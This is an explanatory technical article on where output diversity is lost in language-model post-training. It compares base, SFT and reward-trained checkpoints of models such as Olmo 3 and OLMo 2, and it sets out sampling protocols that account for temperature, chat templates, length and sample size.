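# Output diversity after supervised fine-tuning, measured against base and reward-trained models

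## Training stages and what output diversity means

A chat assistant begins as a base model, a neural network trained on a very large collection of text to continue whatever text it is given. Its developers then train it on examples of good answers, and later on a signal of which answers are better than others. Researchers call everything after the base model post-training. Post-training makes a model far more useful, but it also makes its answers more alike, so ten requests for the same thing produce fewer different replies than they did before. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a paper on the website of the research group EleutherAI, gives the familiar example that ChatGPT seemed to have only a handful of jokes.

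Researchers disagree about which training stage causes the loss of output diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) lists earlier studies that attributed it to preference training (in story writing), the reward step (in creative tasks) and supervised fine-tuning (in reasoning problems). Reward optimization is most often suspected, since maximizing a score favours whichever answer scores highest. But most models first go through supervised fine-tuning, which trains them on example answers. If much of the diversity is lost at that stage, a better reward method can't fully solve the problem, and developers would also have to look at their example answers.

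### From base model to assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict the next token well across a large body of text. For Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, this was up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Many people wrote that text, and they continued similar sentences in different ways, so the model has to spread its probability over many continuations. The pretrained model does not yet behave like an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models, points out that predicting the next token of a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and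 safely.

A base model may already have been trained on some assistant-style text, so the line between base models and assistants is not sharp. Olmo 3's developers, for example, follow the main pretraining run with a "midtraining" run of 100 billion tokens, in which they deliberately include instruction data and worked reasoning.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with a reference answer for each and train the model to predict that answer token by token. For InstructGPT, 40 hired contractors wrote demonstrations of the desired behaviour, producing a dataset with about 13,000 training prompts. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reference answer, averaged over prompts. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, note that a model able to represent any probability distribution would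 minimize this loss by giving the reference answer a probability of one. A dataset with one answer per prompt therefore pushes the model toward a single answer, even without a reward. If the dataset instead held ten answers to "Suggest a pet", seven of them "cat" and three "dog", the loss would be lowest at 70% cat and 30% dog. Real training stops well short of either optimum, and what a model learns on one prompt affects its answers to others, so the optimum shows only the direction in which training pushes the model.

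That dependence on the examples helps explain why recent papers on SFT differ. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports that standard SFT often narrowed a model's choice of board-game moves too early, whereas *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that SFT has no built-in bias toward too little or too much variety.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the SFT checkpoint and replaces reference answers with comparisons. People see several answers to one prompt and say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

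exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. A gap of 1 between the scores then means that people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. In the last step the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), raises the probability of answers that score well.

Left to itself, this would drive the model toward whatever the reward model happens to score highest. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT checkpoint. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, credit the penalty with helping to preserve variety, and they give the exact solution to the combined objective:

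new probability ∝ SFT probability × exp(reward / β).

That protection can be weak. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) sets β to 0.05. If two answers are equally likely after SFT and their rewards differ by 0.1, people would prefer the better one only 52.5% of the time on the Bradley-Terry scale. The formula multiplies its odds by exp(0.1 / 0.05), about 7.4, which gives it a probability of 88%. With a reward gap of 0.5, people would prefer the better answer 62% of the time, but the formula gives it a probability above 99.99%. These probabilities describe the optimum, which actual training may not reach.

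The same formula shows why the order of the stages matters. The SFT probability is a factor in the result, so RLHF starts from the distribution that SFT leaves. If supervised training has lowered an answer's probability to one in ten thousand, only a large reward advantage can make that answer likely again.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. It trains on prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula above so that the reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for an answer to the SFT model's, plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, which leaves an ordinary classification loss. Training on this loss raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The language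 model does not have to generate answers during training.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published post-training recipe, introduced the name and applied the method after preference training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same order for OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3: SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. But one branch of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to RLVR, with no supervised stage.

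### Temperature and top-p

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the simplest way to generate text is to draw each token at random according to those probabilities. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed that this method, called pure sampling, often produced incoherent text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The paper attributed the problem to the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together are drawn often enough to make a passage incoherent. Two settings reduce sampling from the tail, and both also reduce variety.

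Temperature rescales the whole distribution. The model computes a raw score u for each token, and at temperature t a token's probability is exp(u/t) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. At t = 1 the probabilities are the ones the model learned. Below 1, likely tokens become more probable and unlikely ones less probable. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 at t = 1 have probabilities of about 0.61, 0.26 and 0.13 at t = 0.6.

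Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. With p = 0.75, the tokens at 0.50 and 0.30 already reach 0.80, so the third token drops out and the other two become 0.625 and 0.375. Many tokens remain at positions where the model's probabilities are flat, and perhaps only one where a single token is nearly certain.

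A diversity figure describes a model at particular sampling settings. Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, while Karouzos and colleagues used temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95. The latter settings reduce the measured diversity of every checkpoint, however it was trained, and may reduce it more for some than for others, so choosing settings for a fair comparison is itself a problem.

### Per-prompt and across-prompt diversity

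"Varied output" can mean that one question brings many different answers, or that answers to different questions differ from one another. Kirk and colleagues measured both from the same samples. They took 500 prompts and drew 16 answers to each. For per-prompt diversity they applied a metric (a rule that turns a set of texts into one number) to each set of 16 and averaged the 500 results:

per-prompt diversity = (D(O₁) + D(O₂) + … + D(O₅₀₀)) / 500,

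where D is the metric and Oᵢ the set of answers to prompt i. For across-prompt diversity they kept only the first answer to each prompt and applied the metric once, to the pool of 500.

A model can have low per-prompt diversity and high across-prompt diversity. If it always gave the same sensible reply to a given prompt, its per-prompt diversity would be zero, but its across-prompt diversity could be high because questions about tax and questions about soup call for different words. Low across-prompt diversity is a sign that the model uses the same openings and turns of phrase whatever the question. Across-prompt diversity also depends on the prompts, so it is comparable between checkpoints only if the prompts are the same. Most of the dispute over training stages concerns per-prompt diversity.

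### Why the loss matters

Several common techniques depend on giving a model the same prompt many times. In majority voting, a program collects, say, 16 answers to a mathematics problem and keeps the most frequent one. Programmers may also generate 16 attempts at a function and keep one that passes the tests. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are nearly identical, the extra ones use more computation but rarely help. Researchers have therefore used pass@k as a measure of variety, and *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites several studies in which it fell after SFT or reinforcement learning. Variety also matters in story writing and in red teaming, where testers need many different inputs that might make a system misbehave.

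Contested questions raise a different worry, because the missing answers may be views that people have carefully considered. Dierking and colleagues call it "default collapse" when a model's replies to neutrally worded questions concentrate on one perspective and rarely express the alternatives. A user who asks only once sees one reply and can't detect this pattern.

Developers want some narrowing, though. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should be able to recognize the misconception, but it should not state it as true in half of its replies on the subject. Whether a drop in diversity is harmful depends on which answers the model stops giving.

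### A running example

In a hypothetical example, someone gives the prompt "Name a tree" ten times to each of three checkpoints of the same model: the base checkpoint, the SFT checkpoint and the final, reward-trained checkpoint.

| Checkpoint (invented data) | Oak | Pine | Elm | Birch | Maple | Willow | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
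| SFT checkpoint | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Final model | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Ten answers to one prompt give a per-prompt measure of diversity. The simplest metric is the number of distinct answers, which falls from 6 to 3 to 2 across the training stages. All the answers here are correct, so the fall can't come from removing mistakes. This metric ignores how often each tree appears, which other metrics take into account.

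The SFT checkpoint's count of 3 distinct answers is only meaningful in comparison with the other models' counts. The base model gave 6, so the count fell by three during supervised fine-tuning, and the final model gave 2, so it fell by one more afterwards. If the base model had also given 3, the same SFT count would indicate that supervised fine-tuning had not reduced diversity by this measure.

The supervised stage can be judged only by comparing its checkpoint with both the base model before it and the reward-trained model after it. Many published studies make only one of these comparisons. Kirk and colleagues, for example, found less variety after RLHF than after SFT, but their comparison doesn't show how much variety had already been lost by the SFT checkpoint. Comparing a base model with the finished assistant gives the total loss but not how much occurred at each stage. When DPO and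 RLVR both follow SFT, the SFT checkpoint needs to be compared with the DPO checkpoint, because a comparison with the final model combines the effects of both later stages.

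## Choosing checkpoints that isolate supervised fine-tuning

Most developers who publish a base model also publish an "instruct" or "chat" version, but few publish the checkpoints in between. Comparing the two models shows only the overall reduction in diversity, because the instruct model has usually had preference or reward training as well as SFT.

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Answering in the User's Variety*, which studies the tendency of chat models to reply in Standard English whatever dialect the user writes in. They followed ten lineages whose developers had released a checkpoint after every stage. One of their measures is how far a model's replies adopt a user's British spelling, where 0 means not at all and 1 means that the replies differ as much as the users' requests do. OLMo 2 7B scored 0.171 as a base model, 0.120 after SFT, 0.058 after DPO and 0.060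 after RLVR. Comparing only the base and final models would show a fall of 0.111, but the SFT checkpoint shows that 0.051 of this, or 46%, happened before any preference training. For popular families such as Qwen3, Kou and colleagues compared only the base model with the released one, so they could not separate the effect of SFT from that of later stages.

### The text-davinci episode

In 2022, users of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 noticed that some of its answers barely varied. When they asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97. Researchers call this concentration mode collapse, and an influential account linked it to RLHF. OpenAI had published little about how it trained the model, and it became clear only later that the company had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples, without RLHF.

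Other researchers gave the same prompt to text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and found no preference for 97. They measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more widely across tokens. Across four prompts, including one that imitated a Python session, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the tuned models.

These results undermined the original explanation, but they did not rule out RLHF as a cause. The researchers tested only a few prompts and mostly looked at next-token probabilities. A model can have many possible wordings at each step and still end every story the same way. Some people who had generated many poems with both models found text-davinci-003's output much less varied.

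The researchers used the wrong base model, davinci, until readers pointed out that both tuned models descended from code-davinci-002. OpenAI soon moved to withdraw access to code-davinci-002, which made the comparison hard for outsiders to repeat.

Text-davinci-002 also doesn't fit the term "supervised" neatly. OpenAI trained it with ordinary fine-tuning on answers selected by their ratings, so preferences shaped the training data even without a reward model.

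### Releases with a checkpoint after each stage

Some developers now publish their intermediate models and describe how they trained them. The table below lists the main cases. The Olmo 3 figures come from Ettinger and colleagues. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. Laubrock (2026) searched OLMo 2's full SFT dataset and gives its size in *Represented but misread*. "RL" in the table means reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's RL stage combines rewards from programs with scores from a language-model judge, so it is not purely RLVR.

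| Model | Starting weights | Order of stages | SFT data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Olmo 3 7B base | SFT, DPO, RL | 2,268,468 examples with written-out reasoning, mostly from the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | 200,000 prompts; preferred answers from Qwen3 32B, rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Olmo 3 7B Think-SFT | SFT, DPO, RL | 2,152,112 prompts; answers without written-out reasoning | 259,922 prompts; pairs like those for Think, plus pairs ranked by a GPT model |
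| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero | Olmo 3 7B base | RL only | None | None |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | Olmo 3 32B base | SFT, DPO, RL | 2,253,916 examples; same sources as 7B Think | Same method as 7B Think |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | Olmo 3 32B Think-SFT | SFT, DPO, RL | Same recipe as 7B Instruct | Same recipe as 7B Instruct |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 7B base | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 939,344 conversations from the Tülu 3 mixture | Answers from a varied pool of models, ranked by a language model |
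| Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Tülu 3 mixture | Same method as OLMo 2 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Apertus 1.5 8B base | SFT, long-context SFT, RL, DPO, charter alignment | 3,707,851 text samples, plus images and speech | 242,688 prompts; pairs of the model's own answers, ranked by Qwen3.6-27B |

Charter alignment, the last stage for Apertus 1.5 8B, trains the model to follow a published statement of principles.

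The dataset sizes are not directly comparable because the figure for Olmo 3 Think is the number of examples, and many mathematics and coding prompts in that dataset appear up to 16 times with different answers. This could affect diversity, since training on several answers to the same prompt does not push the model toward a single one.

Zephyr 7B has the simplest lineage, with one SFT stage followed by one DPO stage. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study of how post-training changes cooperation in repeated games, used Mistral 7B v0.1 as the base model, Mistral-SFT-Beta as the SFT checkpoint and Zephyr-Beta as the final model.

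Users must request access to the Llama base model for Tülu 3, so Kou and colleagues started their Tülu 3 measurements at the SFT checkpoint. A study that starts there can measure the effect of DPO, but it can't calculate SFT's share of the change in diversity.

Ettinger and colleagues ran RL for 750 steps to make Olmo 3 Think 32B, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps for version 3.1. The two versions share SFT and DPO checkpoints, so a difference in diversity between them would come from the longer RL run.

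### Two supervised stages in Olmo 3 Instruct

Ettinger and colleagues trained Instruct-SFT from the Think-SFT checkpoint, although its name suggests a base model plus one round of supervised training on instructions. They did this because the extra stage improved the results. In a test with an intermediate 7B version, the average benchmark score was 47.8 with the Think stage first and 44.5 without it. The resulting models wrote short answers without written-out reasoning, so their output gives no obvious sign of the earlier stage.

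The Instruct line therefore runs from the base model to Think-SFT, Instruct-SFT, Instruct-DPO and the final model. Instruct-SFT has had only supervised fine-tuning, and comparing it with Instruct-DPO correctly measures the effect of DPO. But the difference between the base model and Instruct-SFT combines the effects of two large supervised runs, so a researcher can't attribute all of it to the Instruct data. Measuring the effect of the Instruct data requires comparing Think-SFT with Instruct-SFT.

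Published comparisons tend to overlook this step. Liu and colleagues treat Base, Instruct-SFT and Instruct-DPO as three consecutive stages. Laubrock correctly lists the Think and Instruct lines as starting from the same base model but omits the later checkpoint they share.

The Think-SFT checkpoint is a weighted average of two checkpoints that Ettinger and colleagues trained with different learning rates. No single training run produced it, but it still qualifies because both checkpoints went through supervised training only.

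### Reward training before DPO in Apertus

Apertus 1.5 applies reinforcement learning before DPO, the reverse of the usual order. Its DPO checkpoint has therefore had reinforcement learning, while OLMo 2's DPO checkpoints have not, so comparing them would mix models with different training histories.

The order of training stages can also change how much each one appears to contribute. Xu and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether answers obey instructions such as a required format. The 8B SFT checkpoint scored 80.2, and applying DPO directly to it added 5.9 points. When RL came first, it raised the score to 85.8, and DPO then added only 3.8 points. The two DPO runs differed slightly, since the model generated eight answers per prompt in one and twelve in the other, but the gains from DPO and RL seem to overlap in part. A late stage could likewise appear not to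 reduce diversity because an earlier stage had already removed the same variety.

Apertus also has two supervised stages. After the main one, the 8B model's score on a test of finding information in very long inputs fell from 54.8 to 8.3. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a second round of SFT on longer inputs, and RL started from the result. The release has a single repository labelled "SFT" for each model size, and a researcher would need to check whether its weights are from before or after the long-input training. If they are from before, a comparison with the RL checkpoint would include the effects of that training as well as those of RL.

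### What RL-Zero adds

If diversity falls sharply during SFT and only a little during the RL that follows, RL may simply have little tendency to reduce diversity. Or it may greatly reduce diversity in a model that still has varied outputs, but have had little left to remove after SFT.

Olmo 3 RL-Zero helps separate these explanations because Ettinger and colleagues trained it with RL directly from the base model. If its answers are about as varied as the base model's, this kind of reward training does not necessarily narrow a model. If they are much less varied, reward training can cause narrowing without SFT, and a small drop in diversity during RL in the Think line would not show that RL is harmless to diversity.

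However, RL-Zero also skips DPO and learned from different prompts than the Think model, so the two differ by more than SFT. The mathematics version used about 13,300 problems, while the Think model's RL stage used 104,869 prompts from several fields. Ettinger and colleagues removed problems that the base model solved in all eight attempts. They also replaced the usual chat format with simple text prompts, which worked much better for a model without SFT. RL-Zero comes in separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, and a mixture of all four. The mixture is the closest match to the Think model's RL stage, but the release includes RL-Zero only at 7B.

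The results may also depend on the details of the reward training. Ettinger and colleagues left out the KL penalty, and including it might preserve more variety.

The instruction data in Olmo 3's midtraining may also have narrowed the base model's outputs before post-training began. Ettinger and colleagues released intermediate checkpoints from base training, so researchers can check by measuring output diversity before and after midtraining.

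### Checking that a checkpoint is supervised-only

A checkpoint's name is not enough to show whether its post-training stopped at SFT. In OLMo 2, "Instruct" is the final model after DPO and RLVR. In DeepSeekMath 7B, which Liu and colleagues also used, "Instruct" is the SFT checkpoint, and the reward-trained model has "RL" in its name. The following steps therefore use the developers' documentation.

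1. Find the exact weights from which the SFT run started. If they are not the base model's, trace them back until you reach it.
2. List every training run between the base model and the checkpoint. Each one should have trained the model to predict given text. Any run that used preference pairs or rewards rules the checkpoint out. If the developers averaged several checkpoints, check all of them.
3. Find out who or what wrote the answers and how the developers selected them. For one part of the Apertus data, Xu and colleagues had a model generate several conversations from each starting text and usually kept only the one that another model scored highest. A checkpoint trained on such data is still supervised-only, but preferences have influenced it, and the study should report this.
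4. Confirm that the next checkpoint in the comparison started from this one. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues ran RL on two different DPO candidates and kept the better result, so the published DPO checkpoint needs this check too.
5. If the documentation is incomplete, compare the models' internal activations. Laubrock used this method to verify that base and post-trained checkpoints derived from the same pretrained weights. It can confirm a common origin, but it can't show which training method the developers used. If no document settles that, leave the checkpoint out of any calculation of the SFT share.

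## Drawing comparable samples from base and tuned models

A base model often continues a prompt instead of answering it, and a diversity metric counts the different continuations as variety. Given the prompt "Name a tree", a tuned model names a tree, while a base model might continue the line as a worksheet ("Name a flower. Name a bird."), begin a story or stop after two words.

Suppose that, in the running example, only three of the base model's ten outputs had named a tree (oak, oak and pine) and the other seven had been different unrelated continuations. The base model would then have 9 distinct outputs and the SFT checkpoint 3. Most of this difference would come from the model learning to answer at all, since the base model named only two different trees, fewer than the SFT checkpoint did. Three answers are also too few to compare with ten, so the researcher would need to keep sampling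 the base model until ten of its outputs named a tree.

Real measurements seem to follow a similar pattern. Karouzos and colleagues tested Olmo 3 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Fewer than a fifth of the base model's attempts passed the tests, compared with 87% for the Think-SFT checkpoint. Yet the base model's outputs varied more in meaning on HumanEval than on 12 of the 14 other tasks, so most of that variety must have come from outputs that were not working programs.

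### Raw completion, few-shot examples and chat templates

The simplest way to sample a base model is raw completion, which means sending the prompt as plain text and keeping whatever follows. Nothing beyond the prompt steers the content, but the sample also includes outputs that don't answer the prompt. These usually make the base model's answers look more diverse than they are, which exaggerates the drop in diversity after SFT.

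Few-shot prompting puts several example prompts with answers before the real prompt. The base model continues the pattern, so it is more likely to answer, but the examples also make its answers more like them. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) measured this effect in Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, using fifteen kinds of text such as letters, haiku and scientific facts. Having one text of the same kind already in the context lowered the surprisal of the next one by 60.5 bits on average, which makes that text about 10¹⁸ times as probable. A text of a different kind lowered it by only 1.9 bits, a factor of about four. If all the examples are one-sentence facts, the base model will mostly produce one-sentence facts, and its diversity will look too low. Using several sets of examples reduces the dependence on any one set. The researcher should compute diversity within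 each set and average the results, because pooling answers from different sets would add variety that comes from the examples.

A chat template wraps the prompt in markers that a tuned model saw during training, such as those that open the user's and assistant's turns. These markers are mostly unfamiliar to a base model, which may be why Olmo 3 RL-Zero did better with plain prompts.

Each of these formats biases the measured diversity of a base model. Raw completion tends to overstate it and few-shot prompting tends to understate it, so reporting both gives a rough range for how much diversity falls after SFT. Khoriaty and colleagues made the common choice of raw completion for the OLMo 2 base model and chat templates for the three tuned checkpoints, so the base model and the SFT checkpoint differ in prompt format as well as weights.

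### How much a chat template narrows output

Prompt format alone can have a large effect on measured diversity. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same instructions, both in the model's full chat template and as a bare instruction. One of the five, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, is an SFT checkpoint, and the others are released instruct models. For six tasks (three on common sense and factual questions, three on story writing), they sampled 512 prompts per dataset and drew 10 answers to each at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They measured the average distance between the answers' sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The table shows the mean over these six tasks, calculated from their results.

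| Model | Chat template | Bare instruction | Reduction with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.412 | 0.503 | 18% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.246 | 0.336 | 27% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.218 | 0.312 | 30% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.245 | 0.392 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.182 | 0.311 | 42% |

Three further tasks were to generate random news, travel recommendations and book recommendations, with 1,024 answers in total for each. A GPT model labelled every answer with one topic, place or title, and Yun and colleagues calculated the entropy of the labels. Across all nine tasks and five models, the bare instruction gave more variety in 41 of 45 comparisons. Many of the entropy figures exceed 1, which is impossible for the normalized entropy that the paper defines, so they are useful only for the direction of the difference.

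The template can greatly affect a comparison between training stages. Suppose the base model behind Tulu-3-8B-SFT had scored 0.60 on the same six tasks (an invented figure, because Yun and colleagues did not measure any base model's diversity). The drop in diversity after SFT would then be 0.19 with the template and 0.10 without it, for the same weights.

To find out which part of the template matters, Yun and colleagues tried two intermediate formats on three of the models. One kept the layout but replaced the special markers with meaningless strings, and the other used only the plain words "user" and "assistant". The plain-word version gave more variety than the full template but substantially less than the bare instruction. Asking for creativity inside the template helped only a little on stories. With a 3B Llama model on ROCStories, a collection of short everyday stories, the average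 distance was 0.199 with the template, 0.226 when the template included a request for creativity, and 0.377 with the bare instruction.

A tuned model given a bare instruction without its template may partly go back to continuing text, so its outputs may not show its true diversity. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the Tülu 3 mixture and tested it in both formats. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the tuned model solved 39% with the template and 24% without it, while the base model solved 26%. On IFEval, the corresponding scores were 31%, 16% and 18%. The bare instruction therefore cancelled the gains from tuning on these two tests, and some of the extra variety may be the same rambling that inflates a base model's diversity score.

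Yun and colleagues also trained a version of the model on plain instructions, with no markers at any point. They conclude that it matched the diversity of the bare-instruction condition. Their results support this on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries (0.716 against 0.667), but not on ROCStories, where the plainly trained model scored 0.398, closer to the template's 0.365 than to the bare instruction's 0.474. Some of the narrowing on stories seems to come from the training examples, whatever the format.

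The chat template is the right format for measuring what users of an SFT checkpoint will see. To measure how far the weights changed, a researcher should also run the SFT checkpoint in the plain format given to the base model and check that it still answers.

### Temperature changes the result without changing the model

Suppose that a model has four possible answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. One way to summarize its diversity is the effective number of answers, which is one divided by the sum of the squared probabilities:

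1 / (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 1 / 0.30 = 3.33.

Four equally likely answers would give 4, and a single certain answer would give 1. At temperature 0.6 the probabilities become about 0.49, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the effective number falls to 2.77. If the software then applies top-p 0.95, the three likeliest answers already reach 0.951, so the fourth drops out and the effective number is 2.52. The model has not changed at all. (The calculation treats each answer as a single token. In longer answers temperature acts on every token, so the effect can build up.)

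The problem remains even when every checkpoint uses the same temperature, because the measured loss of diversity depends on which temperature is chosen. A second, narrower model with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has 1.92 effective answers at temperature 1 and 1.24 at temperature 0.6. If the varied model is the base and the narrower one is the SFT checkpoint, the loss after SFT is 42% at temperature 1 and 55% at temperature 0.6. Four equally likely answers would stay equally likely at any temperature.

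Yun and colleagues found that raising the temperature increased diversity much less with the chat template than with the bare instruction, so the measured effect of the template also depends on the temperature.

Two recent studies of the Olmo family used quite different settings:

| | Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 | Khoriaty and colleagues, OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per prompt | 16 | 10 |
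| Temperature | 0.6 | 1 |
| Top-p | 0.95 | 1 (no cut) |
| Maximum length | 32,768 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Text they scored | Final answer, without the reasoning | Opening of each answer, cut to a common length |
| Prompts | 15 tasks, mostly with 500 prompts each | 300, of which 189 remained after cutting |

Karouzos and colleagues used matched settings for a controlled comparison, so they sampled the Olmo 3 base model below the temperature of 1 that its developers recommend. Sampling at temperature 1 without a top-p cut avoids this, but it includes the incoherent tail that Holtzman and colleagues described, which may be larger in a base model. If the two studies disagree about how much diversity disappears at SFT, the settings could be the reason, so the disagreement would not establish a difference between Olmo 3 and OLMo 2. Temperature 1 with no cut seems the better main setting for a question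 about training, with a second run at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 to show how much the conclusion depends on the settings.

### Length

Answers of different lengths are hard to compare on most metrics. Longer texts repeat more of their own words, so the proportion of distinct word sequences tends to fall with length. The diversity metric used by Khoriaty and colleagues has the same problem. It measures how surprising each answer remains, in bits per byte, to a separate base model that has the other answers in its context. Later parts of a long answer are easier to predict from its earlier parts, which lowers the score per byte.

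To fix this, they cut all the answers to a prompt to the same number of bytes. Each prompt had 40 answers, 10 from each of four checkpoints, and the shortest set the length. They counted bytes rather than tokens because the number of tokens in a text depends on the model's vocabulary. They dropped any prompt whose shortest answer had fewer than 50 bytes, since the cut answers would have been nearly empty.

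This removed 111 of the 300 prompts: 50 of the 200 from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and 61 of the 100 from NoveltyBench, a benchmark for varied answers. On AlpacaEval the very short outputs came mainly from the base model, and on NoveltyBench from the SFT checkpoint, which answered some questions in a few words. The remaining prompts mostly call for longer answers. Questions with a one-word answer, where a tuned model could easily repeat one answer, were the most likely to drop out. Khoriaty and colleagues also scored all 300 prompts without cutting the outputs and found the same ordering of the checkpoints, so length does not explain that ordering.

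Cutting answers to the same length also limits the comparison to their openings, and a tuned model may begin in a standard way and vary later. It removes variety in length, which Yun and colleagues found to be greater with bare instructions than with templates.

Karouzos and colleagues scored full answers with a lexical metric that divides the number of distinct word sequences by the number expected for a text of that length. They report that output length did not explain the ordering of their models. Scoring both full and truncated answers is safest, because if diversity falls in both, length is not the main cause.

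### Reasoning traces

Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before the final answer and a base model may not, so a metric applied to the full text could compare reasoning plus an answer with an answer alone. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning from every output before computing any metric, including quality metrics. Their results therefore describe the diversity of final answers, and two outputs that reach the same answer by different reasoning can count as nearly identical.

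Removing the reasoning before scoring works only if the model finishes it. With a limit of 100 tokens, a Think model would usually still be reasoning when it was cut off, leaving no answer to score, so the protocol that Khoriaty and colleagues used for OLMo 2 would fail on Olmo 3 Think. Even with a generous limit, researchers should report how many outputs from each checkpoint never reach an answer.

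Switching the reasoning off is a different intervention, which Karouzos and colleagues also tested by starting the model's reply with an empty reasoning section. For summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the average embedding distance of Think-SFT's answers was 0.083 when the model reasoned first and 0.249 when it did not. Researchers should report which of the two interventions they used, since the results can differ by a factor of three.

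### Number of samples

The average distance between pairs of answers has the same expected value for 10 answers per prompt as for 16, and a larger sample only makes it less noisy, but the number of distinct answers tends to rise with sample size. Suppose that a base model chooses evenly among 100 answers and a tuned model gives only four, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With 10 samples, the expected counts are 9.6 and 3.5, so the tuned model appears to keep 37% of the base model's diversity. With 16 samples, the counts are 14.9 and 3.8, and the share falls to 25%.

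The metric of Khoriaty and colleagues moves in the other direction, because the scoring model predicts each new answer more easily as more answers enter the context, even when the answers are quite diverse. They therefore advise keeping the number of answers fixed across all the models in a comparison. Discarding answers can make the numbers unequal. If a filter removes four of the base model's ten answers and none of the tuned model's, the comparison is between six answers and ten.

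### Reading probabilities without sampling

For short answers, a researcher can avoid sampling by listing the possible answers to a prompt such as "Name a tree", multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in each one (or adding their logarithms), and calculating the effective number of answers from the result. This uses the model's own probabilities at temperature 1, without sampling noise, a top-p cutoff or a choice of sample size.

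The sum of the listed probabilities also measures how often the model names a tree on the list. If the total is 15% for a base model and 95% for the SFT checkpoint, SFT has taught the model to answer. Dividing each probability by the total then shows how the model spreads its choices when it does name a listed tree, which separates SFT's effect on answering from its effect on diversity.

The method needs a fairly complete list, including variants such as "oak", "Oak" and "An oak", and it doesn't work for stories or long explanations. It also depends on the prompt format. Khoriaty and colleagues instead use log-probabilities from a scoring model to score text that another model has already generated, so their scores still depend on temperature, length and the number of samples.

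### A sampling protocol

Each row below gives a step and the sign that something has gone wrong with it.

| Step | Sign of a mistake |
|---|---|
| Sample the base model by raw completion and read at least 50 outputs. Report the share that answer the prompt. | Many outputs continue the question, change the subject or stop at once. |
| Sample the base model again with several sets of few-shot examples. | Answers copy the examples' topic or form, or diversity changes greatly from one set to another. |
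| Sample the tuned checkpoints in their chat template and in the base model's plain format. | Diversity rises sharply in the plain format. If quality also drops to the base model's level, the tuned model has stopped answering. |
| Use temperature 1 and no top-p cut for every checkpoint, then repeat at 0.6 and 0.95. | The percentage lost at SFT differs clearly between the two runs. |
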